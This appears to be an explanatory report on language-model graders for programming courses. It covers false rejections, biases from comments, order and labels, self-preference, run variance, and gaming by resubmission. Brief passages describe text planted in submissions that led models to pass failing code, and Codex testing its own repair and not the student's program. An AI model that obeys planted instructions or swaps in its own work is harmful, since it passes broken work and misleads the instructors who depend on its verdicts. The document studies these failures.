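|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% |
| MBPP | 35.9% | 74.1% | 87.9% |

GPT-4o's acceptance rate for faulty programs, already below 4% on both benchmarks, fell to zero. In effect, it became stricter with all programs, and because it had rarely accepted faulty ones before, nearly all of the change came from rejecting more correct ones.

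Results for the other models varied. Claude Sonnet 4.5's false rejection rate on HumanEval rose from 26.2% with the first prompt to 36.0% with the third. Mistral Small, an open model, rejected fewer correct programs when it had to give an explanation, but when it also had to supply a repair, it rejected more than it had with the first prompt. The average false rejection rate across all five models and three benchmarks rose from 41.9% to 60.7%.

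The third prompt asked for the yes or no before anything else, so the request to explain and repair faults, rather than the explanation itself, led models to reject the code. One plausible reason is that such a request implies that there are faults to find.

Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 false rejections by the reason the model had given. Nearly half (48.2%) were broad claims that the logic was wrong, often without an input that would show the error. In 14.1% the model had added a requirement that wasn't in the task, in 13.2% it had reported an error in a boundary case that the code handled correctly, and in 11.7% it had misread the task. Complaints about style or speed were rare. The explanation sometimes contradicted the verdict. Of GPT-4o's 61 contradictions, 93% were rejections whose explanations described why the code was right.

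Given these reasons, Jin and Chen propose a better prompt, which would require the model to quote the requirement the code violates and give a specific input on which it fails. They didn't test this, but it would make a rejection much easier to check, because somebody could run the program on that input.

### What 2026 models achieve

In November 2026, Farrag repeated the experiment with six current models from six companies, including Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. With the original programs and scoring, these models rejected 14.9% of the correct programs when they gave only a verdict and 20.3% when they also had to explain and repair. Both rates are about a third of the original ones. Asking for explanations and repairs still raised the false rejection rate by 5.4 percentage points, compared with 18.8 in the original experiment.

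Farrag also found that many of the "correct" programs in the benchmarks were incorrect. Jin and Chen's code for verifying the MBPP programs loaded the tests but never ran them, so it passed every program that loaded, including 252 of the faulty ones. The 533 pairs of MBPP programs covered only 91 tasks, so one bad reference program could count against a model several times. One task asks for the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by the input. The benchmark's answer for 7 is 6, but 6 factorial is 720, which isn't divisible by 7.

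After correcting the labels, Farrag found that the six models rejected 3.7% of the correct programs when they gave only a verdict and 5.9% when they also gave an explanation and repair. They accepted about 1% of the faulty programs in both cases. Many of the rejections that had looked like errors were right. In 29 of 39 cases where a late check found a defect in a supposedly correct program, at least one model had identified that defect. The corrected rates may be slightly too low, because Farrag searched for defects mainly in programs that a model had rejected.

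Some of the corrections depend on what counts as correct. Twenty-nine of the programs failed only at a numeric limit, for example when a result was too large for the variable that held it. If those programs count as correct, the false rejection rates are 5.0% and 8.7%. Instructors of a first-year course that hasn't taught such limits would probably want to count these programs as correct, and would need to say so in the rubric.

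The next table applies these results to the class of 200, with 60 wrong programs and 140 correct ones. The last two rows use Farrag's corrected labels.

| Grader and material | Source of the rates | Wrong programs passed | Correct programs failed | False share of passes | False share of fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative grader | The example above | 24 | 21 | 17% | 37% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, Java functions | Crupi and colleagues | 30 | 39 | 23% | 57% |
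| GPT-4 Turbo, student exam answers | Ballestero-Ribó and Ortiz Martínez | 5 | 52 | 6% | 49% |
| Six 2026 models, verdict only | Farrag | Under 1 | 5 | Under 1% | 8% |
| Six 2026 models, explanation and repair | Farrag | Under 1 | 8 | Under 1% | 12% |

On these figures, asking for explanations and repairs makes about three more students with correct programs fail, but it gives useful feedback to students whose programs are wrong. When the models correctly rejected a faulty program, their explanation identified the fault in 99.5% of cases, as judged by other models Farrag used, and 93.1% of the repairs passed the task's tests. A course might avoid the extra failures by asking for the verdict first and requesting an explanation in a separate step, only for programs that fail. Farrag mentions this option but didn't test it.

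The choice of model matters more than the prompt. When the prompt asked for an explanation and a repair, the share of correct programs rejected ranged from 5.2% for GLM 5.3 Flash to 27.4% for GPT-6 Luna, before the labels were fully corrected. Claude Opus 5.5, a larger model than Haiku, rejected 3.8% of correct programs, compared with 18.6% for Haiku, and asking for explanations and repairs affected it much less.

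Mahmud's results for chip designs show a similar imbalance. Twelve models, some current and some older, judged 114 pairs of correct and faulty modules. Eleven missed at most 3.5% of the faulty modules, but the share of correct modules rejected ranged from 2% for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 59% for GPT-4.1, an older model. In these false rejections, models repeatedly misapplied the language's rules, invented requirements, or objected to constructs that the language allows. Asking the same model five times and taking the majority verdict didn't help, because more than 90% of the modules got the same verdict all five times.

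Student programs will probably be harder to judge than the programs in these benchmarks. Farrag's programs were short functions from collections that have been public for years, so models may have seen the solutions in training. Most of the faults were also planted, and Mahmud found that planted faults are easier to catch. On the same 42 designs, the twelve models missed 28 of 504 real faults and 9 of 504 planted ones. Those real faults came from programs that language models had written, and students' mistakes may differ from both these and planted faults.

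### Running the proposed repair

When a model rejects a program and supplies a corrected version, a computer can run both. Jin and Chen used this to build a filter for false rejections. It runs the original and the repair on the task's tests and on further inputs that GPT-4o generates from the task description. The outcome then decides whether the rejection stands:

- If both programs pass and give the same outputs on the further inputs, the repair was unnecessary and the filter changes the verdict to a pass.
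- If the original passes and the repair fails, the model has broken a working program, and the filter again changes the verdict to a pass.
- If the original fails and the repair passes, the model found a real fault and the rejection stands.
- If both fail, the filter falls back on the task's own tests and asks the model to judge again, up to twice. If that settles nothing, the rejection stands.

Suppose a student writes a correct version of `largest`, which returns the largest number in a non-empty list. A model rejects it because it would crash on an empty list, and adds a line to handle that case. The assignment rules out empty lists, so the original and the repair behave identically on every permitted input, and the filter restores the pass. Now suppose the student's function wrongly starts its search from 0, and the model's repair corrects this. For the list −7, −2, −5, the original returns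 0 and the repair returns −2. A test with that list fails the original and passes the repair, so the filter keeps the rejection.

In Jin and Chen's study, the filter reduced the average false rejection rate from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval, from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP and from 51.0% to 24.0% on QuixBugs. It also slightly increased false acceptances for most models, because some faulty programs pass the available tests.

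The filter had less to correct in Farrag's replication. With the MBPP tests actually running, it reversed 62 of 195 rejections of supposedly correct Python programs, which lowered the false rejection rate from 12.5% to 8.6%. Many of the rejections it left in place were justified. In 64 cases, the original and the repair gave different outputs on a valid input. The task description supported the repair in 57 of these cases and the original in 2. Examples from the task description worked about as well as the hidden tests, so the method doesn't need a large test suite.

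The filter checks only rejections, which is a serious limitation for grading. If a model passes a broken program, there is no repair to run, so the wrong verdict stands. A course can do better because it usually has a reference solution and can compare every student's program with it on many inputs, whatever the model's verdict.

Students should also run a suggested repair before adopting it. Farrag's models suggested 121 repairs for correct programs they had rejected, and 35 of those repairs failed the tests or didn't run.

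Giving a model the ability to run code doesn't ensure that it runs the student's code. Farrag had Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, review 300 HumanEval programs with permission to run Python. It used commands in 171 of the reviews, but in 168 of those it replaced the program with its own repair and ran only that. It ran the submitted program just once. The agent accepted none of the faulty programs, but it rejected 18.2% of the supposedly correct ones, which was higher than the six models' average when they ran no code.

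Showing a model the results of a few test runs had only a small effect. When Farrag added the results of running the examples in the task description, false rejections fell from 16.0% to 14.4%, but with the corrected labels there was no clear change. It is safer to use tests to mark correctness and the model for the explanation.

### What tests settle and what they leave open

A program that gives the wrong answer on a valid test is incorrect, however well it is structured. Tests also make grading errors easier to fix, because a teacher who finds a bad test can correct it and regrade the whole class in minutes. When a model misreads a program, the error may affect only that student, so a teacher may have to find each misreading separately.

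Tests can still pass wrong programs and fail correct ones, as the Auckland data show. Students there made 33,749 submissions, of which 26,787 compiled, meaning the computer could translate them into runnable programs. The instructors' tests and GPT-4's tests gave the same result on 86.7% of those. Alkafaween and colleagues reviewed the other 3,568 by hand and attributed 1,257 of the disagreements to GPT-4's tests and 1,260 to the instructors'. The remaining 1,051 came from unclear assignments or from programs that behaved unpredictably.

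Excluding the unclear cases, the instructors' tests and GPT-4's tests each graded 95.1% of the programs correctly, but they made different kinds of errors. The instructors' tests tended to err by passing wrong programs, and GPT-4's by failing correct ones.

GPT-4's tests passed only 23 wrong programs, mostly because they missed edge cases. For example, GPT-4 tested palindromes with an even number of letters but none with exactly two, which three of the programs handled wrongly. In an exercise on finding a number in a grid, all of the instructors' tests searched for −1, so a program that could find only −1 passed. The assignment also didn't specify what to do when the number wasn't there, and 757 programs behaved unpredictably in that case.

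Published benchmarks have the same weakness. Before their study, Crupi and colleagues checked the tests for 210 Java tasks and found that in 26 of them, a function that did nothing or returned a fixed value passed. Teachers can check their own tests in a few minutes by submitting an empty function and one that always returns the same answer.

Partial credit is harder to automate. The simplest rule awards the share of tests passed, but that score can differ greatly from how much a student understands. If eight of ten tests for `largest` use only positive numbers, the version that starts from 0 gets 80%. A student who writes a perfect search but misspells the function's name gets nothing, because the tests can't call it. In Auckland, 6,962 submissions didn't compile, so tests alone would give them zero. A person or a model can read such programs and recognize a sound idea. This is a good use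 for a model grader, although it brings back the risk of giving credit for an outline.

Tests that check only output also can't show whether a program is well designed. One of the Barcelona exam problems asked students to count the ones in a sorted list of zeros and ones, and required them to use the sorting to save time. A program that goes through the whole list still gives the right output for every input. If the tests checked only the output, some of the programs that GPT-4 Turbo was counted as wrongly rejecting on that problem did break the assignment's rules. A timed test on a very long list would catch most of these programs.

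Courses should therefore run every program on tests that staff have checked against the assignment, and use the results to decide the marks for working behavior. A model or a person can grade what the tests can't, including programs that won't run. If a model's assessment of a program conflicts with the test results, someone should look at the program, because the tests may be wrong.

### How serious a wrong grade is

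Counting wrong passes and wrong fails ignores the size of each error, while averaging the errors in points ignores the pass mark. Sahoo, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *The Compliance Paradox*, propose a severity measure that combines the two approaches. They developed it to study manipulated submissions and found that planted text led several of the nine models to pass failing code. Resistance to this manipulation did not simply increase with model size.

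For an awarded grade $a$ and a warranted grade $w$, both out of 100, the severity is

$$S = \min\bigl(100,\; k\,(a-w)\bigr)$$

where $k$ is 3 if the error turns a fail into a pass and 1 otherwise. With a pass mark of 50, Sahoo and colleagues give four examples:

| Warranted grade | Awarded grade | Inflation in points | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 95 | 10 | 10 |
| 30 | 90 | 60 | 100 |
| 45 | 65 | 20 | 60 |
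| 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | | 22.5 | 42.5 |

The first student would have passed anyway, so the extra 10 points count once. The third student gains twice as many points and also moves from a fail to a pass, so the severity is six times as high. The formula gives 180 for the second student, but the cap reduces this to 100.

The choice of 3 as the multiplier does not come from the data. With a multiplier of 2, the mean severity in the example would be 37.5, and with 5 it would be 52.5. A high value might suit a course that certifies people for safety-critical work, while a course that uses grades mainly for feedback might not need a multiplier. Because severity is capped, a multiplier of 3 gives the maximum to any false certification that adds 34 points or more, so raising a 49 to an 83 counts the same as raising a 0 to a 100.

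The measure also isn't suited to false rejections. If a program deserves 60 and gets 40, the formula gives −20, which offsets another student's inflated grade in the average. A grader that makes many errors in both directions could therefore have a low mean severity. A course comparing graders should calculate severity separately for inflated grades and false rejections.

Sahoo and colleagues measure severity from the grade that the same model gave the work before anyone altered it, rather than from the warranted grade. This isolates the effect of the alteration but leaves out the model's ordinary mistakes. If a program deserves 30 and the model gives it 60 both before and after the alteration, the measured severity is zero, although the student has passed with a program that should have failed. To measure ordinary grading errors, a course would need warranted grades for at least a sample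 of the work.

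## Grades that change when the quality of the work does not

Two equally good submissions should get the same grade. Researchers can test this without knowing the correct grade. They have a model grade a program, change something that doesn't affect the program's quality, and have the model grade it again. They can also resubmit the same program unchanged, switch to another model, or have the model grade other submissions first. Model graders have sometimes failed each of these checks, though the size of the grade changes varied widely.

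### Comments, names and unused code

*Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) used programs that people had written for a coding contest in C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go. For each language, the researchers chose 200 problems, each with one correct and one incorrect program, and removed all the comments. They then made six kinds of change that didn't affect what the programs did. Four added comments that called the programmer an expert, called the programmer a beginner, said the code was correct, or misdescribed the task. The other two renamed variables and added a function that the program never used. Six models judged whether each program was correct.

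The comment with a misleading description of the task changed accuracy the most, by an average of 15.3 percentage points across all the models and languages. The beginner comment changed it by 5.6 points, new variable names by 4.3 and the unused function by 3.1. GPT-4o accepted 86.5% of the correct Java programs without the misleading comment and 59.8% with it, a fall of 26.7 points, or about 53 of the 200 programs. It also rejected more of the incorrect Java programs (78.5%, up from 63.3%), so the comment made it stricter with both correct and incorrect code.

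Misleading comments also occur in honest work. A student who starts from last week's file may forget to change the description at the top. The student should lose marks for that mistake if the rubric covers documentation, but the models were judging only whether the code solved the problem.

The beginner comment is more worrying for fairness because students can lose marks for being modest. Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted 67.2% of the correct JavaScript programs, but only 48.4% when a comment said the author was inexperienced. Comments that vouched for the code made models more lenient, which a student could exploit.

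Moon and colleagues also tried telling the model to write test cases before judging, though only with Gemini 2.0 Flash and only on Python. The effect of the misleading description on correct programs shrank from 10.8 points to 3.3, but the effect of vouching for the code barely changed (from 8.4 points to 8.1). The new prompt also lowered the share of correct programs that the model accepted when no comments were added, from 79.7% to 63.8%. The model still had to predict the results of its tests, whereas an autograder runs the program and ignores the comments.

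Crupi and colleagues took 236 Java and 96 Python functions that GPT-4 Turbo had correctly accepted and rewrote each one without changing its behavior, for example by turning one kind of loop into another or swapping two independent lines. GPT-4 Turbo rejected 21% of the rewritten Java functions and 36% of the Python ones. Some of those reversals may be random variation. Because the researchers started only with functions that the model had accepted, any random change of verdict had to be a rejection, and they didn't report how often the model's verdict changed when it graded the original code again.

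Both experiments used old models. Current models judge short programs much more accurately, so irrelevant details should affect them less, but neither experiment shows how much less.

### Labels, order and matters of taste

Information next to the code can also affect a verdict. Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, gave models pairs of answers to the same coding task, one correct and one wrong, and asked which was better. They left the answers unchanged but added a short note about each, always meant to favor the first answer. The table shows how often Qwen3-4B, a small open model, picked the correct answer.

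| Note about the first answer | Right answer shown first | Right answer shown second |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% | 75.4% |
| It is an improved version | 76.7% | 65.5% |
| It is long and detailed | 57.6% | 80.2% |

The first row shows that order alone affected the model, which did better when the right answer came second. Calling the first answer an improved version made the model more likely to choose it, whether it was right or wrong, while calling it long and detailed made the model less likely to. A larger commercial GPT model was also affected. Its accuracy at choosing the correct unit test fell from 77.5% to 62.5% after a note said that the right answer came with rich formatting and trivia.

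Teachers usually have a model grade one submission at a time, so these results apply most directly to courses that instead rank students' work by comparing pairs. They are also a reason to remove anything from the prompt that the rubric doesn't need, such as a note that the student has resubmitted.

*Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) reports order effects in larger models too. It compares 13 models' choices with those of developers who had picked between two AI suggestions while working. For code completion, Claude Sonnet 4 agreed with the developer in 68% of the cases where it chose the same suggestion in both orders, but in only 56% of cases overall. In chat, the models also preferred longer explanations of code, while developers preferred shorter ones. If an assignment asks students to explain their program, a model with that preference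 may reward padding.

Marks for readability and documentation depend most on taste, and a model's preferences may differ from those of experienced programmers. In *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026) had 73 experts compare 2,944 pairs of Python solutions that differed in commenting, readability, complexity or division into functions. The experts' preferences were spread across a six-point scale, while most models mainly chose the two ends. GPT-5's ratings were spread similarly to the experts' but often differed from theirs on individual pairs.

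The models' stated preferences also predicted their choices poorly. Many picked one option when Mokhova and colleagues described the options in words and the opposite one when they showed the code. Qwen3-8B matched its stated preference 90% of the time, but reversing the order of the options revealed that it was choosing by position. A rubric that requires a comment on each function's purpose leaves much less room for such preferences than one that requires only "good commenting".

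### Writing style

The best evidence that style might not matter much in programming comes from Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*. They wrote correct answers to 20 math questions, 20 Python tasks and 20 essay prompts. They then rewrote each answer in three ways without changing its content: with grammar mistakes, in informal language, and with phrasing typical of non-native speakers. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B graded all the answers from 1 to 10, with instructions to ignore grammar, style and informality.

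The penalties for essays were large. Informal language lowered grades by 1.90 points with Llama and 1.20 with Qwen, and non-native phrasing lowered them by 1.35 and 0.90. Programming penalties were close to zero. The largest, for non-native phrasing with Qwen, was 0.15 points and wasn't statistically significant. Jadhav and colleagues suggest that style has less influence on grades when a task has a checkable answer.

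That explanation is plausible, but 20 tasks are too few to rule out a small penalty. The published figures for that 0.15-point difference imply a 95% confidence interval from about −0.1 to 0.4. On a 100-point scale, the upper end is a 4-point penalty, enough to fail a student just above the pass mark. The human scores for all the answers were between 7 and 10, so the study didn't test borderline or failing work, where a grader has more to decide. The researchers also wrote the answers themselves, and real students who make mistakes in English may also use less common variable names and structure their code in unusual ways.

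The result is compatible with that of Moon and colleagues because the two groups changed different things. Jadhav and colleagues changed how the answers were worded, while the most harmful comments in Moon and colleagues' experiment made a false statement about the task or the author. A model's grades could be unaffected by spelling and still change in response to a false comment.

Many programming assignments also include prose, such as a design report or an explanation of results in a notebook. For those parts, the essay results are probably the better guide. Telling the model to ignore style didn't remove the essay penalties. It may have reduced them, but Jadhav and colleagues didn't try a prompt without that instruction.

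### From style to disadvantage for a group

A penalty for a style puts a group at a disadvantage only if that group uses the style more than others do. Suppose a model takes 5 points off programs with comments in informal English. If 30% of non-native speakers and 10% of native speakers write such comments, the penalty lowers the non-native speakers' average by 1.5 points and the native speakers' average by 0.5, a gap of 1 point. If both groups write them equally often, the penalty creates no gap, but it is still unfair to every student who gets it.

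Moon and colleagues and Jadhav and colleagues both measured the penalty, but neither team measured which students would receive it. To show that a group of students is disadvantaged, researchers would need the students' own programs, the grades those programs deserve, and information about the students. They could then check whether the model's errors are worse for one group. A gap between groups in the model's grades wouldn't be enough, because the grades their programs deserve might differ too.

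Another method is to keep the work the same and change only what the model is told about the student. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025) reports that the researcher Warr gave ChatGPT 3.5 identical pieces of school writing with different descriptions of the student, and the scores varied with race, social class and type of school. No such test on student code appears to have been published, with either descriptions or names. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) is similar, but it studies whether a description of the user changes the code a model writes, not the grade it gives.

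One note that Zhao and colleagues tested associated the first answer with "minority groups" and gave no other information. When the general-purpose model Qwen3-4B had to choose the correct unit test, this note lowered its accuracy from 58.4% to 47.1% if the correct test came first, and raised it from 71.1% to 75.7% if the wrong test did. The label therefore made the model less likely to choose the test that carried it. This is weak evidence of prejudice, though, because notes about formatting and length had even larger effects in the same direction, and the model gave a usable verdict on only about 44% of the inputs.

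A model may infer a student's background even if nobody mentions it. *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025) found that GPT-4o made larger errors in grading essays by non-native speakers when it had correctly identified them as non-native. This association may not be causal, because the essays that most clearly reveal a writer's first language may also be harder to grade. Code contains less prose than an essay, but comments and variable names can still reveal a first language.

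Students who write comments or variable names in a language other than English also face the risk that a grader will understand them less well. *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026) examines how reliably models judge code comments in English, Dutch, Chinese, Greek and Polish. But models wrote those comments, so the paper doesn't measure the effect on students' grades.

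Language models might also make some assessments fairer. *Explain in Plain Language Questions with Indic Languages* (2024) describes exercises in which students read code and explain it in their own language. A model turns the explanation into a program, and the grader checks whether that program behaves like the original. Students with limited English can show that they understand the code, although the paper doesn't compare their grades with those they would have received for explanations in English.

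The nearest evidence on disability concerns teaching materials and feedback rather than grades for code. *Marked Pedagogies* (2026), which studies feedback on writing, cites evidence that models choose stereotyped learning content when told about a student's disability, race or gender. A grader doesn't need that information. Staff can remove names and student numbers from files before grading, which takes little effort and prevents the most direct kind of bias. A student's way of writing is harder to remove, so a course with many non-native speakers should also compare the model's errors on a sample of their work with its errors on other students' work.

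### Whether models favor AI-written code

If a model grader overrated AI-written code, students who wrote their own programs would lose marks relative to classmates who didn't. Crupi and colleagues reported a large difference between the ratings of AI-written and human code. For each judge and each source of code, they subtracted the share of functions that passed the tests from the share the judge accepted. A positive result means the judge overrated the code. For Java, GPT-4 Turbo overrated every model's code, by 0.19 to 0.41, and underrated human code by 0.47.

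Most of that difference could come from how the researchers chose the code. The human functions were the benchmark's reference solutions, all of them correct, so a judge could only underrate them. Many of the models' functions were wrong, and a judge could overrate those. A fair comparison needs human and AI-written programs that are equally good.

Crupi and colleagues found little sign that models favored their own code over other models' code. Only GPT-4 Turbo showed a statistically significant preference, and the effect was negligible.

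Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) studied the same question in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, using problems in math, factual knowledge and programming. Eleven models compared their own answers with those of seven others. Stronger models chose their own answers more often, but mostly because those answers were right. However, when their own program was wrong and the other one was right, large models such as Qwen2.5 72B still chose their own about 50% to 75% of the time. Longer reasoning before the verdict reduced this tendency.

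A student may submit code written by the same model that grades it. If the model misinterpreted the assignment when writing the program, it may misinterpret it in the same way when grading. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 across eleven models between accuracy in judging programs and accuracy in writing them. Before choosing a model, staff can therefore check it by having it solve the assignment and running its solution through the tests.

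In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (Alexander, 2026), seven models completed an assignment based on one for third-year statistics students at the University of Toronto, then graded their own and one another's projects with a 26-item rubric. On average, a model gave its own final project about 9 percentage points more than the other six models gave it, but the gap varied widely. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave its own projects 37 points more than the others did, and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave its own 23 points more, while Claude Opus 5.5 gave its own 7 points less.

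Those figures reflect each model's general strictness as well as self-preference. Haiku and Gemini were generous to most projects, and Opus was strict with most. AI had also written every project, so there was no student work for comparison. None of these three studies compares AI-written coursework with equally good coursework by students, so they don't show whether a model grader rewards students for using AI.

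### Repeat runs

A model can give the same submission different grades on different runs. A setting called temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each piece of text. At zero, the model always chooses the most likely next piece, but the results can still differ. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) explains that the output can change slightly because companies process many users' requests together and because some models send each request through different parts of the network.

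Hajizada and colleagues measured this in their machine-learning course by having four OpenAI models grade the same homework from 23 students five times:

| Model | Students with the same total in all five runs | Largest spread for one student |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 65.2% | 1.0 point |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 47.8% | 3.0 points |
| GPT-5 | 13.0% | 5.0 points |
| GPT-5 mini | 13.0% | 6.5 points |

The researchers attribute the difference mainly to temperature, because they could set it to zero for GPT-4.1 but to no lower than 1 for the GPT-5 models. The models differ in other ways too, so the comparison can't confirm this, but it does show that the more capable model isn't necessarily more consistent. Between runs, 7.9% of GPT-5's labels of low, medium or high confidence also changed, while none of GPT-4.1's did. Staff who use those labels to decide which grades to check would check different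 students depending on the run.

Alexander's results for newer models show similar variation. When a model graded the same final project three times, its scores differed by almost 4 percentage points on average, and all three were identical for only 12% of projects. The average difference ranged from about 2 points for GPT-6 Sol to 5 for GLM-5.3 Flash. Students who revise their work after feedback could easily mistake these differences for progress or decline. About half of the changes in score after the second revision were no larger than the grader's variation on unchanged work.

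Human graders are also inconsistent, and a model can be fairer than they are in this respect. *Integrating LLMs for Grading and Appeal Resolution in Computer Science Education* (2025) compared repeated runs of ChatGPT and Gemini with two human graders who each graded the same work twice in an object-oriented programming course. Repeated runs of the same model agreed most closely, especially at temperature zero, while the human graders differed from each other and from their own earlier grades.

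But a grader may give consistent scores because it overlooks faults. Alexander planted seven faults, one at a time, in a project that had scored well, then had each model grade every version. Only one fault, the use of simulated instead of real data, changed the scores substantially.

### Changes of model

Switching to another model usually changes grades much more than repeating a run with the same one. When all seven of Alexander's models graded the same first drafts, the strictest and most generous graders for a given writer's projects differed by 28 points on average, while repeated scores from a single grader differed by 6. The eighteen models on Jukiewicz's course also differed widely in strictness.

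The ranking of the projects changed less. Excluding Haiku, whose grading was erratic, the correlations between the models' scores ranged from 0.78 to 0.99. Scaling everyone's marks can correct for one model's strictness, but it won't help if one model grades half the class and another grades the rest. This could happen unintentionally, for example if the course platform updates its model between the deadline and the last late submission.

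To detect such changes, *Validity Arguments For Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) recommends having the model grade the same set of answers in every grading period. Because the answers stay the same, any change in their grades must come from the grader. A programming course could keep a few dozen old submissions to regrade, including several near the pass mark, and record which model version graded each student's work.

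### Grading order and conversation history

A teacher who has just read ten weak submissions may grade the eleventh more generously. Something similar can happen when a model grades a whole class in one conversation, because each new request includes the earlier submissions and grades.

Zhou and colleagues tested this at the City University of Hong Kong. Their 180 submissions were reading reports on research papers, not code. Grok graded the first 50 reports in separate conversations, then all 50 in one conversation in alphabetical order, and then all 50 in one conversation in reverse order. The researchers ran each arrangement three times and averaged the grades.

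Separate grading and alphabetical order agreed at only 0.374 on a version of the ICC that ignores differences in overall strictness. Agreement was 0.511 between separate grading and reverse order, and 0.532 between the two orders. Single runs of Grok on all 180 reports, each graded separately, agreed at 0.67 or better. Averaging three runs should have made the agreement between arrangements higher than that, so the history probably affected how the reports ranked.

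Grading in one conversation also shifted the overall level of the grades by a statistically significant amount. The level didn't differ significantly between the two orders, but individual reports still moved up or down relative to others. A student's grade could therefore depend on the file name, which in many courses begins with their surname.

The effect may not be as large for code, because correctness is a more objective criterion. The problem can arise when a teacher pastes one program after another into the same chat window. Software that sends each submission to the model as a separate request avoids it.

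### A student near the pass mark

Small random errors matter most for students close to the pass mark. Suppose a program deserves a 52, the pass mark is 50, and the grader's errors follow a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 5 points. The student fails if the grade is more than 2 points (0.4 standard deviations) too low, which happens about 34% of the time. A student who deserves a 48 has the same chance of passing.

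Averaging several runs reduces this risk. If the errors in different runs are independent, the average of $n$ runs has a standard deviation of $5/\sqrt{n}$. But averaging does nothing about an error that every run shares. Suppose the model also misreads part of the program in every run and takes off 3 points it shouldn't. The grades then vary around 49 instead of 52. In general, for a warranted grade $w$, a shared error $b$, a pass mark $c$ and random errors with standard deviation $\sigma$,

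$$P(\text{fail}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{(c - w - b)\sqrt{n}}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations. For the student who deserves 52, this gives:

| Runs averaged | Chance of failing, random error only | Chance of failing, random error and 3 points too strict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 58% |
| 4 | 21% | 66% |
| 9 | 12% | 73% |
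| 25 | 2% | 84% |

With random error alone, averaging gradually produces the right result. With the shared error, it makes the wrong result more certain.

Some graders have a standard deviation lower than 5. In *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a model graded 435 handwritten exams four times, using a list of yes-or-no criteria. The differences between runs imply a standard deviation of about 0.8 points out of 40, or 2 out of 100. With that deviation, the student who deserves 52 would fail about 16% of the time. Most of the real students were too far from the pass mark for this to matter, and 94.7% either passed all four times or failed all four times. The other 23 passed in some runs and failed in others.

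Averaging a model's repeated scores helps more when more of its error is random. *Evaluating Generated Commit Messages with Large Language Models* (2025), which had models rate the short notes that programmers write about code changes, recommends averaging to make scores more stable. But stable scores can still be wrong. *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (2026) compared repeated model scores for conversations with scores from human raters. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, each model's repeated scores agreed with one another at 0.89 to 0.97, but with the human scores at only 0.56 to 0.75. Most of the disagreement with human raters was the same in every run, so combining runs barely improved accuracy. Mahmud's majority votes on chip designs failed for the same reason.

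Zhou and colleagues got no reliable gain from averaging a model's runs either. They took the 29 reports that teaching assistants had graded B or lower and counted how many were in the lowest fifth of each model's ranking. GPT's three runs placed 7, 8 and 7 of them there, but their average placed only 5. Grok's runs placed 7, 8 and 9, and their average placed 7. A random ranking would place about 6 there on average, so neither model was much better than chance at finding the weakest reports, and averaging did not fix that.

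## How students can game a model grader and what limits it

A student games a grader by raising the grade without improving the work. Some ways of doing this are older than language models. For example, weak tests pass programs that don't solve the problem, like the Auckland program that could find only −1 in a grid. Other ways depend on the model. If it rewards length, polish or flattering claims, students gain by adding them, and if its scores vary between runs, they gain by resubmitting. It may also follow instructions that a student has written into the submission.

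Hidden tests and a precise rubric limit what students can gain from weak tests and polish. Resubmission and planted instructions need more explanation.

### Resubmitting until the grade is high

*Large Language Model as an Assignment Evaluator* (Chiang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a course on generative AI at National Taiwan University with 1,028 students. GPT-4 Turbo graded six of the assignments, which were essays and other written answers. The students ran the grader themselves and handed in whichever evaluation they preferred. A free allowance covered about 80 runs over a two-week assignment. In a survey at the end of the course, about 150 students pointed out that the same work could get different scores, and one compared the process to "spinning a slot machine."

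The gain from this is easy to calculate. Suppose each run gives the warranted grade $w$ plus an independent error that follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the best of $n$ runs counts, the expected grade is

$$E[\text{best of } n] = w + \sigma c_n, \qquad c_n = n\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\,dx$$

Here $\varphi(x)$ is the height of the standard bell curve at $x$, and $\Phi(x)$ is the share of the curve below $x$. The integral adds up the cases in which one run has the error $x$ and all the others have lower errors. For five runs, $c_5$ is about 1.163. With a standard deviation of 5 points, a student who submits the same program five times gains about 5.8 points on average.

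The table also shows the chance that a program deserving 45 reaches a pass mark of 50.

| Runs | Expected gain if the best counts | Chance of passing if the best counts | Chance of passing if the average counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 16% | 16% |
| 2 | 2.8 | 29% | 8% |
| 5 | 5.8 | 58% | 1% |
| 10 | 7.7 | 82% | Under 0.1% |

With the same standard deviation, the best of 80 runs would add about 12 points. The gain is smaller when the grader is more consistent. If the standard deviation is 2 points, the best of five runs adds only 2.3 points. Errors that a model repeats on every run don't increase the gain, because resubmitting doesn't change them.

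A course can remove this incentive to retry by grading the final version once, after the deadline, and counting only that grade. Students can still use the grader for practice, but a lucky practice score doesn't carry over, so the expected gain from retrying is zero. Averaging several runs of the final version also removes the gain, and it makes the grade depend less on luck. Chiang and colleagues suggest either averaging or allowing fewer attempts, but allowing fewer attempts only reduces the gain, which is still 2.8 points with two attempts in the example.

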